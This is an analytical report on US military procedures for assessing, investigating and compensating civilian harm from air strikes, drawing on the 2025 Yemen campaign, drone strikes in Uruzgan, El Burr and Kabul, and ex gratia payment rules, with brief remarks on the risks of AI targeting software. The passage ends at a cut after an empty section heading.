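The instruction defines this standard more generously than the phrase suggests. Assessors first ask whether there is reason to believe that American operations harmed civilians. If there is, the standard is met unless other information gives greater reason to believe the opposite, so evenly balanced evidence is enough. Assessors do not need imagery, and they can give a range when the number of dead is uncertain.

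Before 2023 the military claimed to use the same standard, but McNerney and colleagues concluded that the one it applied was "higher than advertised". Files obtained by The Times show that assessors regularly dismissed reports because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage often lasted only minutes or seconds. In January 2017 a strike in Mosul's Zerai district killed 16 civilians. The assessors had 1 minute and 22 seconds of video, saw no civilians in it and rejected the report. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper.

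Aerial video that shows no bodies is weak evidence that a strike killed no civilians. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which assessments from aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases where ground investigations found them. Suppose other evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a strike on a house killed civilians. If video misses the dead as often as it did in that study, and never shows bodies when nobody died, a video without bodies should lower the probability only to about 58 per cent, and the report of civilian deaths should still be accepted. The 21 cases are few and come from one war, but the error rate would have to be much lower for a video without bodies to justify a confident rejection.

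Assessors also held small discrepancies against witnesses. One witness correctly reported that three bombs had hit an electrical substation in east Mosul. The military rejected his report because its records differed from his account that the third bomb came 15 minutes after the second and failed to explode. It reversed that decision only after Khan visited and told it that at least 18 civilians had died.

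Internal assessors sometimes catch mistakes that nobody else could. Before a strike in Ramadi in 2015, operators saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Analysts later watched the 17 minutes of grainy footage on a large screen and concluded that the object was a person the size of a child. After a strike in Mosul killed 21 people gathered for dinner, the assessment recorded that a representative of the US aid agency had warned beforehand that the children on the surveillance video probably lived there. The relatives could not have known about the warning without the file.

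But internal investigations have particular difficulty detecting misidentification. If analysts mistook a civilian for a fighter before the strike, the records will show a dead fighter and no civilian casualty. In the Pentagon's files, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the credible cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. The two groups of cases are not strictly comparable, but Lewis and a colleague had predicted such an undercount in a dissenting footnote to the 2018 review, reasoning that few troops were present to discover the truth. A program that proposes people as targets can also mistake civilians for fighters, and assessors who start from its label will tend to repeat the error.

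### The commander's approval

The assessment then goes to the commander or a delegate. Approval means that the assessors did the work properly, that the report meets the formal criteria and that its conclusions agree with the information in it. The commander can also send the assessment back with guidance, give it to a different unit, ask another command to redo it, or order a fuller investigation.

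The rule against involvement covers the people who carry out the review and the assessment but not the officer who approves them. The regional commander, who has the power to approve, is also accountable for the operations in his region, though he may be far removed from the individual strike. If he wants the truth, he can get a great deal done. One officer told McNerney and colleagues about a team of ten whose only job was to reconstruct three days of coalition strikes in sequence, "like a movie", to work out whether a particular bomb had hit a particular building. But he can also approve a thin file if he would prefer not to know, because a conclusion of no harm is consistent with a file in which nobody looked for any. For example, a special operations unit dealt with a report of up to nine deaths near Raqqa in one paragraph. The unit had reviewed its own strikes, which the 2023 rules would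 now forbid.

After approval, the command must still reopen a case or start an investigation if new information could change the result. In 2025, prompted by civil society groups, Africa Command did so for a 2018 strike in Somalia and added a third death to the two it had admitted. In the annual report that recorded this change, the Pentagon also acknowledged that eight civilians were killed in a January 2018 raid on Al Baghdadi, Iraq. These corrections count in the system's favour, but they took seven or eight years. McNerney and colleagues found that reassessment gets harder with time because staff who know the region move on.

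The family may never hear about the investigation. The Pentagon must publish a yearly list of the incidents it accepts, and some commands have published monthly or quarterly summaries, often with about a sentence per case. Before Khan's lawsuits, fewer than 20 assessments from the war against ISIS were public. People whose reports the military rejects cannot see its reasoning, so they do not know which missing detail might have changed the outcome.

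### Command investigations

"Assessments tell us what happened, and investigations can tell us why," McNerney and colleagues write. The instruction also asks assessors to record causes, but The Times found that the older forms had no boxes for particular causes and that the few fields for lessons were mostly empty or redacted. A command investigation would be the most likely way to learn whether a program had ranked the target or an operator had ignored its warning.

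Commanders may order an investigation if the assessment leaves questions open, if there may have been misconduct short of a crime, or if the matter is complex or important enough. They can also investigate without doing an assessment first. They do not have to investigate unless there is evidence of a crime. Assessors recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of the 216 credible cases in Khan's files, and no file contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. A Pentagon spokesman told The Times that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a cause for discipline.

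After an ambush in Niger killed four American soldiers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) described the Army's version of a command investigation, in which the investigator interviews all available witnesses, reviews imagery and reports, and visits the scene.

Investigators did much less when the dead were foreign civilians. In the 228 investigations that CIVIC and Columbia read, which were the military's fuller inquiries, officers visited the site in 16 per cent of cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 per cent. Among 1,311 first-level assessments from Iraq and Syria, Khan found one site visit and two cases with interviews.

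Danger explains some of this. A team cannot safely walk around a town held by the enemy, so some investigators asked witnesses to meet them elsewhere or local partners to take photographs. But officers who did neither rarely explained why, and commanders and military lawyers accepted their conclusions anyway, the researchers wrote in a 2026 article for Just Security. Many officers also lacked the skills. They came from other duties and too often had no training in interviewing, the researchers added.

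The U.S. military rarely visits the sites it bombs. The best-known exception followed the strike of 17 March 2017 on two ISIS snipers in Mosul's al-Jadida district, which killed more than 100 civilians. The pilots had hit their target. A team of 12 American investigators spent several weeks on the case and inspected the site twice. They found that dozens of people had been sheltering in the basement and that the bomb had set off explosives stored in the building. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020), the investigators needed to visit the site to find the bodies and needed relatives' help to identify them. The strike video and intelligence file would not have revealed the bodies.

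In July 2016 a special operations task force bombed what it took to be ISIS staging areas in Tokhar, in northern Syria. The task force then carried out a full investigation of its own strike, which concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians, "intermixed with the fighters", might have died and found no negligence. Khan went to the village in 2018, collected the names of the dead house by house and counted more than 120. Villagers told her that ISIS had not been near the houses. The investigation had the same formal status as the one in Mosul but ended very differently, which suggests that victims can learn very little from an inquiry's title.

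The 2023 instruction would not have stopped the task force from investigating itself, because its bar on involved units does not cover command investigations. It does order the Army to lead the writing of further guidance, including minimum questions, qualifications for investigators and methods for working remotely in hostile areas. That guidance would deal with several of the faults found at Tokhar.

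McNerney and colleagues also report that investigations carry a stigma of wrongdoing, so the military restricts who sees them. Even people involved in a strike often never read the findings and so could not learn from them, a problem that more thorough investigations would not fix.

### Yemen in 2025

The first large test of the new procedure was the 52-day American bombing campaign in spring 2025 against the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. By 1 February 2026 the regional command, US Central Command, had accepted that three strikes more likely than not harmed civilians. Together they killed 153 people and injured 243. The Pentagon had initially found civilian casualties in two operations in all of 2024, according to *DoD Releases 2024 Civilian Casualties Report* (2025).

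| Strike | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 243 |

These figures come from the Pentagon's table. The text below it reverses the figures for Saada, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. The totals match the table, since the text's figures would give 132 killed and 264 injured. An anonymous official also told The Intercept that one strike had killed 68 (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). The strike hit a detention centre holding migrants, many of them Ethiopian. The error is probably clerical, but it went to Congress in a document meant mainly to report deaths.

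No one interviewed witnesses or visited the site in any of the three cases. The Pentagon explained each time, in almost the same words, that the area was contested. It relied on American intelligence, imagery and open sources, which it called a significant amount of reliable information each time. It also says that "the involved unit" conducted no interviews, an odd phrase because the instruction bars such a unit from the assessment.

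The explanation is persuasive for site visits, since American officers were not going to visit Saada. It is weaker for interviews because, as the two researchers point out in Just Security, these can take place by phone or video. Calls from an American investigator might put people living under the Houthis at risk. But the Pentagon could have gone through an aid group or spoken to survivors who had left, and it does not say whether it tried.

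On the other hand, the new standard appears to have worked as its drafters intended. Under the older practice, a report from hostile territory had a good chance of being rejected if there had been no site visit and there were no witnesses. Here the military accepted 153 deaths without a visit or witnesses, but it could not say much about why people died. The published entry for Saada does not mention migrants or a detention centre, and describes the strike as one against a declared hostile force. The Pentagon decided not to pay victims of any of the three strikes.

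Fifteen more incidents, all raised by NGOs, were still under assessment nine months after the last of the three strikes. Central Command's civilian harm team had meanwhile shrunk from ten people to one.

### Why the counts differ

Outside groups nearly always count more dead than the Pentagon does. McNerney and colleagues collected the figures for 2017 and 2019, and The Intercept reported those for Yemen.

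| Place and period | What is counted | Pentagon or US-led coalition | Outside count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, 2017 | Killed and wounded | 240 | 774 to 1,600 (Amnesty International, Airwars and others) |
| Syria, 2019 | Killed | 21 | 490 to 1,118 (Airwars) |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | Killed | 108 | 559 (United Nations mission) |
| Yemen, spring 2025 | Killed | 153 | At least 224 (Airwars); at least 238 (Yemen Data Project) |

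The gap between the Pentagon's and Airwars' death counts is by far the smallest for Yemen. The Pentagon accepted about two-thirds as many deaths there as Airwars recorded, compared with about 4 per cent of Airwars' lower figure for Syria in 2019. The difference for Yemen is 71 deaths, so the gap might close if the 15 pending cases average about five deaths each. That assumes Airwars and the Pentagon agree about the three strikes already decided, and that Central Command finishes the pending cases.

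The Pentagon attributes such differences mainly to methods. It says that some NGOs and journalists interview people on the ground while others rely heavily on media reports, and that this information alone can be incomplete or wrong. Its own assessments can also draw on planning data and intelligence that outsiders never see.

The Pentagon does have information that Airwars lacks. Airwars compiles its figures largely from local news and social media and cannot check claims against flight records, which is one reason its totals are ranges. In a war with several air forces, it may blame the wrong one. But the Pentagon's extra information is mostly about the target. McNerney and colleagues found that intelligence work concentrates on the enemy and leaves few resources for understanding the civilians nearby. They also found that officials had not consulted outside sources enough before deciding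 that a report was not credible. *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022) reports that McNerney called Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison". That judgement carries some weight because the Pentagon had paid for the research.

Khan's comparison of the military's files with the strike sites also suggests that planning data and intelligence are not enough to correct outsiders' errors, because the military's figures were most accurate where outsiders had already counted the dead. About 37 per cent of the reports the military accepted began with a ground investigation by journalists or an NGO, and in those cases its death toll roughly matched theirs. In the other accepted cases, Khan found nearly twice as many dead as the military had.

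In an earlier investigation for The New York Times Magazine in 2017, Khan and Anand Gopal started from strikes rather than reports, so they did not have to decide which reports to believe. They examined nearly 150 coalition air strikes in Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

Some of the difference comes from rules about what to include. The annual report covers only American-operated weapons. The American military planned the 2015 strike on Hawija, but Dutch aircraft dropped the bombs, so the dead would not appear in the American total. The coalition against ISIS, by contrast, attributes harm to the whole coalition, never to one country, which leaves families unsure which government to approach.

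The Pentagon also excludes civilians who, in its view, have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. In 2025 American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that they said belonged to drug traffickers. The Intercept counts more than 120 dead that year and calls them civilians. The administration calls them "narcoterrorists", without producing evidence, and Southern Command reported no civilian casualties. Better video or more interviews might establish who was on a boat, but the two sides would still disagree about whether a drug smuggler is a civilian.

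## What the records of three drone strikes show

The US military has released enough documents about a few of its strikes for outsiders to trace a mistake from the first sighting on video to any payment the family received. Three cases are especially useful: the strikes on a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a pickup truck near El Burr, Somalia, in 2018, and a car in Kabul in 2021. In each, people watching drone video mistook civilians for enemies. Software did not make these identifications, but a targeting program could make the same errors or encourage its users to make them.

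### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, a dozen American special operations soldiers were walking to the village of Khod to look for insurgents. Five miles to the north, more than two dozen Afghans set out in two SUVs and a pickup truck on the long drive to the main highway. They included students, shopkeepers, people going to see doctors, several women and as many as four children under six. Most were Hazaras, a minority with good reason to fear the Taliban, and they were travelling together for safety.

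The crew of an American gunship noticed the vehicles at about 5 a.m. and saw two of the drivers flash their headlights at 5:08. Six minutes later, the soldiers radioed that their captain, who had authority over air strikes in the operation, intended to destroy the vehicles and everyone in them. He still had to establish that the people were armed and posed an imminent threat. From then on, a Predator drone crew in Nevada and a team of video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, were gathering evidence for a decision he had already partly made.

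The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011) contains the military's transcript of the crew's conversations, which covers most of the next four hours. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* condenses the newspaper's account. At 5:15 the pilot thought he saw a rifle, but the camera operator said it might be a warm spot on the infrared image. By 5:34 both believed they had seen one, and the crew began calling the travellers "MAMs" (military-aged males) instead of "individuals". Two minutes later the screeners reported a child. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour and demanded a still image. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle.

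Successive reports described fewer and older children. The pilot told the soldiers about "two possible children", the camera operator later described them as adolescents or teenagers, and at 7:40 the pilot passed on a screener's revised view that there was only one teenager. The soldiers' radio operator answered that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous, though nobody had clearly identified a weapon.

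The crew also read innocent behaviour as a sign of guilt. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew felt sure they were Taliban. When the camera showed no weapons, the pilot explained that Afghans hid them under their clothes. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* interprets this remark as treating the lack of evidence as suspicious in itself. American eavesdroppers had overheard talk of a Taliban unit gathering somewhere in the area, and the crew assumed the convoy was that unit. By 8:43 the vehicles had turned and were 12 miles from the soldiers. The crew supposed the vehicles were trying to outflank the soldiers.

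Shortly before 9 a.m. the captain called in two helicopters, which hit the first and third vehicles with missiles. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*. The Americans at first counted 15 or 16 dead, all men, while village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four. Another 12 people were injured.

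The aircrews realised something was wrong within half an hour, but the headquarters in Kabul did not hear of civilian casualties until early evening. That same day, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, went to apologise to President Hamid Karzai and ordered a command investigation. Major General Timothy McHale led it, with five senior officers and five legal staff. They interviewed survivors in hospital two days after the strike, took more than 50 witness statements and drew up a 66-foot timeline. A UN expert on counter-terrorism later called McHale's report "a model of accountability and transparency".

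McHale blamed the Predator crew for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless, and the command posts for failing to analyse the information they had. His team found 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed predisposed to confirm the target and 13 where it had altered the screeners' assessments to fit. The crew's squadron commander objected that the air controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived. The geographer Derek Gregory studied the released file for *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay on his blog Geographical Imaginations. He thinks both McHale and the commander had a point, because the crew adopted an interpretation that others had already formed and then made it stronger.

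McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). These were administrative letters, and no one faced a court-martial. A reprimand could go into an officer's official record, while an admonishment stayed in a local file. McHale, an Army officer, could recommend discipline for Army commanders and staff but not for the Air Force crew he had criticised most, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate its own people. The general who did so conceded "faulty communications" but found no inappropriate bias towards striking. The Air Force released five of his report's 38 pages.

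Several weeks after the strike, American officers visited the villages to apologise and pay the families. Gregory reports that they made 23 death payments of $5,000 each and paid $3,000 for each injury. The newspaper's figures are $4,800 and $2,900, probably because it converted the amounts from afghanis at a slightly different rate.

### El Burr, 1 April 2018

Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam accepted a lift in a pickup truck on their way to visit relatives. Several of the men in it belonged to al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that controlled the area, and one ran the group's local police. The Intercept (2023) reconstructed what happened next from the redacted Army investigation, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and from interviews with the family.

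A special operations task force was watching the truck by drone. Its analysts logged each "adult male" who got in or out, but disagreed about whether four or five were on board and did not report this. Somali officials put the number at seven. After the first missile hit the truck, the Americans saw what they took to be one survivor running away and fired again. The survivor was Luul, in a long green garment that covered everything except her face, hands and feet, with Mariam in her arms. American policy at the time required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. Sarah Harrison, then a lawyer at the Pentagon, questioned why nobody had repeated that assessment before the second strike.

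The next day U.S. Africa Command's *U.S. conducts airstrike in support of the Federal Government of Somalia* (2018) announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. Somali media immediately disputed this, and two Somali intelligence officials told the Associated Press that a woman was among the dead. Africa Command compared these reports with its records and found them "not credible" because, according to a declassified document quoted by Airwars, intelligence sources indicated that everybody in the truck was an adult male. The command thus relied on the analysts' mistake, or something close to it, to reject evidence that they were wrong.

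Meanwhile the task force had its most experienced analysts review the video again, and they found the woman and child. An investigating officer appointed from the task force's own ranks confirmed this in June 2018. He identified time pressure as the biggest factor in the error and noted that some team members had never analysed such video before. Yet he found that the strike had complied with the rules and that nothing in the procedures had caused the error. He recommended that senior analysts remind their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed. The Intercept saw no sign that anyone acted on this.

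Luul's husband asked how the military could admit killing two civilians and also say it had followed the rules. The two findings are legally compatible, but together they should worry a commander. If everyone followed the procedures and a mother and child were still killed, the procedures allow it to happen again.

The investigator's finding did not reach Africa Command's headquarters, whose leaders told Congress that they had killed no civilians in Africa. In March 2019 Amnesty International published a report on other strikes in Somalia. That report, questions from Congress and a rise in the number of strikes led the head of the command to order a review, as PBS's *U.S. military admits civilian deaths in Somalia airstrike* reported. The review found the El Burr file, and U.S. Africa Command (2019) admitted the two deaths on 5 April, a year and four days after the strike. It blamed a "reporting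 error" that it believed to be isolated.

That belief is doubtful, because Africa Command had judged two more reports of civilian harm from 2018 credible without announcing either, as The Intercept (2019) found from another released document. Both incidents involved partner forces, and in one the American troops said they had not fired, so the command may have thought it did not have to report the harm. But in its internal review of the other, a raid on an al-Shabaab site that local media described as a school, the command accepted that civilians had died and blamed the group for using human shields.

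U.S. Africa Command reopened the case at the prompting of civil society groups, re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people. On 14 August 2025 it announced a probable third civilian death, withholding the details to protect surviving relatives (U.S. Africa Command, 2025). The Department of War's annual report, which went to Congress on 10 August 2026 according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), described the victim as "a teenage male". Neither the command nor the department named him. In 2023 The Intercept had identified a third civilian as Yusuf Dahir Ali, a 20-year-old student on his way home for the school holidays, whose body lay beside the truck. He may be the same person, though the ages do not match. Somali officials were unsure whether two other passengers, a poet and a village elder, were members of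 al-Shabaab or just had to deal with it, so as many as five civilians may have died.

Luul's brother Abubakar, who speaks and writes English, got no answer to the messages he sent Africa Command from April 2019 on. A legal group, Humanus, took up the case in 2023, and in September 2025 the command sent it a letter that confirmed the deaths but called a condolence payment "not feasible". The command told Al Jazeera, for its report *‘Killed us twice’*, that armed groups might confiscate, extort or tax the money. Extortion is a danger in areas that al-Shabaab controls, but Abubakar lives part of the time in Mogadishu, the capital, and he points out that the same fear does not stop the United States from sending Somalia millions of dollars in aid. The command also declined to meet the family because of threats to American personnel, though its head was in Mogadishu on the date of the letter.

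### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before this strike, an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans during the American evacuation. Intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. Drone operators followed a car for eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing an attack and fired when he was inside a residential compound. American officials announced that they had destroyed a vehicle loaded with bombs.

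The New York Times found that the strike had instead killed ten members of one family, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

The Secretary of Defense then ordered an investigation by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no part in the operation. Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, but the US Department of Defense published a short summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties). Said concluded that everyone involved had believed the car was a threat, mainly because of how they interpreted the intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants. He attributed the deaths to errors of execution,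 breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust information that fits what one already believes. He told reporters that evidence of a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians.

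He also concluded that nobody had broken any law, including the law of war. That law judges attackers on the information they had at the time, and Said stressed that his team had far longer to study the evidence than the operators did. That point seems fair for the final two minutes but weaker for the eight hours. Confirmation bias affects which information people take in, so a crew that discounts every sign of innocence will honestly believe it saw none. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on what the operators saw and dismissed during the day, which the Pentagon's summary leaves out. A lawsuit later led to the release of some of the video and part of an earlier Central Command inquiry.

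General Said left discipline to the chain of command, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one. Within weeks of the strike, it had promised condolence payments and help with relocation. The relatives were still waiting for compensation in October 2021 (Pierson and Yam, 2021, *An errant U.S. drone strike killed 10 members of their family*). In 2022 American officials helped some of them, including two of the driver's brothers, move to California, but the Pentagon had still not made the payments by May 2023 (The Intercept, 2023).

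### The three compared

| | Uruzgan | El Burr | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators saw | Three vehicles before dawn, people praying, possible rifles, possible children | People getting into a pickup truck, later one figure running | A car making stops over eight hours |
| What they inferred | A Taliban force moving to outflank American soldiers | Only adult male members of al-Shabaab | An imminent attack on the airport |
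| Civilians killed | 23 by the villagers' count | 3 admitted, possibly 5 | 10 |
| Who first exposed the error | The aircrews | Somali media and officials, then the task force's own analysts | Journalists |
| Days until the military admitted it | 0 | 369 for the woman and child, 2,692 for the third victim | 19 |
| What the public could read | Summary of findings after three months, over 2,000 redacted pages after 15 months | A denial, a short admission, then the redacted file in 2023 | A short summary, then part of an earlier inquiry |
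| Who was disciplined | Six Army officers, by letter | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the families received | An apology in person, about $5,000 per death and $3,000 per injury | Condolences, no payment as of September 2025 | A public apology and, for some, resettlement; no payment as of May 2023 |

The military did best in Uruzgan, where it had the strongest reasons to. McChrystal believed that each innocent person killed created ten new enemies, and he had already tightened the rules on air strikes. American troops reached the wreckage in two and a half hours, and investigators could talk to survivors in military hospitals. By the time of the Kabul strike, the United States was leaving Afghanistan. In Somalia, it had few soldiers on the ground and less need to win over the villagers near El Burr.

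Access cannot explain everything, though. A reporter found Luul's relatives in Mogadishu, and the family had been writing to Africa Command for years. Good access and a motivated commander also did not protect the people killed in the Uruzgan convoy seven months after McChrystal's new rules took effect.

### What such records can prove

Records like these best show what people said and did at the time. The Uruzgan transcript proves that the screeners reported a child and that the crew doubted the report. Without it, the officers involved could have claimed that nobody had seen any children, and a survivor would have struggled to contradict them.

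The records are much weaker evidence of how often this kind of guesswork goes wrong. In all three cases the public file exists mainly because someone outside the military pressed for it. Central Command released the Uruzgan papers after the American Civil Liberties Union sued, and the El Burr finding might still be unpublished if Amnesty had not asked about other strikes. Nobody knows how many similar files have never attracted attention. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need the records of strikes where the guesswork turned out to be right, and nobody outside the military has those. For a related reason, Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, a study for the campaign group Article 36, asks states to publish transcripts of ordinary operations as well as notorious ones.

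The El Burr strike supports a stronger inference than the other two, because the investigator found that the team had used its standard procedures. It would be surprising if those procedures had failed only in the one strike that Africa Command re-examined under pressure, but the file doesn't show how often they failed.

The records the military releases are also incomplete. At least 400 pages of the Uruzgan file are missing, along with the drone video and the chat messages the units used for much of their work. The file has no interviews with the drone's two camera operators, and Gregory thinks the team probably never questioned them, although one had helped dispute reports that children were present. The Pentagon removed every image of Luul and Mariam from the El Burr file. A former drone strike analyst told The Intercept that the images would show how obvious the mistake was, while the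 task force's investigator, who saw them, blamed haste. Without the images, outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts.

Investigators and witnesses also know the outcome of a strike when they look back on it. Some officers who watched the Uruzgan video afterwards told a reporter that it plainly showed women and probably children. Gregory is sceptical, since those officers already knew who had been in the vehicles, and the people who watched it live had found women very hard to make out. Findings of confirmation bias call for the same caution, because ignored warnings are easy to pick out once you know they were right, and many crews must have ignored warnings that were wrong.

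No comparable public record exists for CIA strikes. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so it does not have to follow the Pentagon's rules on assessing civilian harm. The US government has not disclosed how many strikes the CIA carried out in Somalia. Families who suspect the CIA of a strike have no equivalent of the El Burr file to request, and may not be able to find out whether the strike was American.

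### The wrong label and the discounted warning

In these files, a label tends to stay once it is attached, and this recurring error matters for software that proposes targets. In Uruzgan the captain intended to destroy the vehicles before anyone had sighted a weapon, and the crew interpreted everything they saw afterwards to fit that intention. Near El Burr the label "adult male" remained in place after the strike and served as grounds for rejecting the first reports of a dead woman.

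People also demand more of contrary evidence than of evidence that agrees with them. The Uruzgan crew accepted a blurred shape as a possible rifle but wanted a still image before it would believe a child was present. It also gave weight to observations that deserved none. Suppose the crew had begun with a one-in-five chance that the convoy was Taliban, and had let each of five observations double the odds: the gathering before dawn, the prayer, the lack of visible weapons, the intercepted calls and the turn away from the soldiers. The odds would rise from 4 to 1 against to 8 to 1 in favour, or about 89 per cent. But peaceful travellers in that area would have produced most of these observations about as often as fighters, and the turn away from the soldiers should, if anything, have lowered the odds. The chance should have stayed at about one in five.

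Holder explains the crew's behaviour differently. He argues that the Americans were trying to satisfy the conditions for a lawful strike (weapons, military-aged males and a hostile manoeuvre) and so never seriously asked whether the people might not be insurgents. He does not accuse anyone of knowingly shooting at civilians. He acknowledges that his evidence is a single case, but notes that the military's investigators treated most of this behaviour as normal. If he is right, warning crews about bias will not help much, because the rules encourage them to act this way.

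Software could help with some of this. Excitement would not affect it, and it could be designed to keep an unresolved report of a child on the screen until somebody gives a reason for dismissing it. It could also be designed to apply the same standard of proof to identifying a rifle as to identifying a child. But the Uruzgan crew already had independent warnings from the screeners and explained them away. Operators who trust a program's label and have a commander waiting could also explain away a program's warning.

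A program that learns from past cases brings a further risk, because it depends on people having labeled those cases correctly. For a year Africa Command's records listed everyone in the El Burr truck as an adult male. The Intercept reported that after another strike in Somalia, in August 2018, the command announced four dead terrorists, although its internal assessment had found only two of them armed and only three associated with al-Shabaab. Amnesty concluded from interviews with seven people that three of the four were civilians. A system trained on such records would learn to repeat their errors, and testing it against the same records would not reveal them.

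## Ex gratia payments to civilians

The Pentagon can acknowledge that it killed a civilian in combat without owing the family anything. The Foreign Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat, so a family like Luul Dahir Mohamed's can hope only for an ex gratia payment, and a commander decides whether to offer one.

American forces have made ex gratia payments to civilians in every significant operation since the Korean War, as Gluck (2020) notes in *An Examination of U.S. Military Payments to Civilians Harmed During Conflict*. In Iraq, the payments were justified partly by local custom. After a fatal car crash, two sheikhs would negotiate a small sum for the funeral, and the party at fault would pay it. The payments also had a military use, according to In These Times' *The Price of One Iraqi Life*. Insurgents were paying civilians less than $100 to plant a roadside bomb, and a condolence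 payment might create some goodwill to counter that.

For years the rules were loose, and commanders paid from their units' ordinary budgets or from a fund for urgent relief and reconstruction. Congress gradually added Syria, Somalia, Libya and Yemen to the countries where they could pay, and asked for annual reports. When a researcher requested the reports for 2014 to 2018, the Pentagon replied that it had none because it had not used the particular powers Congress had asked about. It had paid Afghans and Iraqis from other funds in those years. The researcher argued in Just Security that five of the seven laws she had cited required a report whichever fund the money came from.

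In December 2019 Congress replaced this patchwork with section 1213 of the yearly defence act, which appears in the notes to Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code.

### Who may pay, and whom

Section 1213 lets the Pentagon spend up to $3 million in each calendar year until the end of 2033 on ex gratia payments for civilian deaths, injuries or property damage. The harm can occur in any country, but it must result from the use of force by American troops, by a coalition that includes them, or by a force supporting either. The Pentagon may not use any other money for ex gratia payments for harm done by the armed forces' use of force, so a commander who runs out of money, or whose request the Pentagon turns down, has no other fund for such payments.

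The Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*, which the Pentagon's policy office issued in June 2020, let regional commanders approve payments or delegate that power. An authorised commander can offer up to $5,000 for each person killed or injured, or whose property was damaged. A more senior officer, such as the head of a joint task force, can offer up to $15,000. The regional commander or someone he designates must approve anything higher. The commander must take legal advice and keep a record, and should normally make the offer within 90 days of the incident. That period had long passed by the time the military admitted the deaths at El Burr.

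The regulations bar payments to anyone who took part in hostilities or assumed the risks of supporting military operations, and to residents of a place whose population as a whole is at war with the United States. Commanders also may not make a payment that an armed group is likely to seize, extort or tax. They may pay when the enemy was to blame for putting civilians in danger, for example by using them as human shields, provided that American or allied forces did the damage.

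The recipient must also be "friendly to the United States". Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International objected that the law of war does not divide civilians into friendly and unfriendly ones, as Emmons (2020) reported in *The Pentagon has a new process for paying for civilian deaths*. Congress removed the requirement from section 1213 in December 2021, according to CIVIC's *Reference Guide*, but it is still in the regulations, which the Pentagon had promised to replace by February 2022. The Pentagon announced in its annual report for 2023 that it had begun updating them, but its report for 2025 still listed the 2020 version, which contains the requirement, as the one commanders use.

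The bar on payments for people who took part in hostilities seems reasonable when the military has identified them correctly. But if analysts mistook a shopkeeper for a fighter, and the later assessment repeats the mistake, his widow gets nothing. In AI-supported targeting, the mistake could begin with a program's label, and she would have no way of learning that. Just Security's *DOD's New Ex Gratia Policy*, written by a member of CIVIC's staff, proposes giving civilians the benefit of the doubt when the information is not definite.

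### Why there is no form to fill in

The Pentagon says these payments are not a legal duty, an admission of wrongdoing or compensation for what the family lost. The regulations call them "nominal" and forbid commanders to pay the value of a loss or try to restore people to their position before the attack, since that would get around the combat exclusion in the Foreign Claims Act. The officer who hands over the money must make clear to the recipient that it is not compensation.

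That probably explains why there is no application form or appeal. Offering them would imply that families have a claim that an official could wrongly refuse. The regulations give families no step to take. The commander starts the process by reviewing the incident reports, then weighs a list of factors and decides whether a gesture would be useful.

Families still request payments, usually through advocates, and Congress has partly recognised this. Since December 2021 the law has required the Pentagon to have procedures for receiving, evaluating and responding to allegations of civilian harm. The response may be an acknowledgement, condolences or a payment. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also had to list pending and denied requests, with reasons, in its quarterly reports to the congressional defence committees. These changes help Congress more than they help families, who still cannot appeal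 a refusal to anyone else.

### The record since 2019

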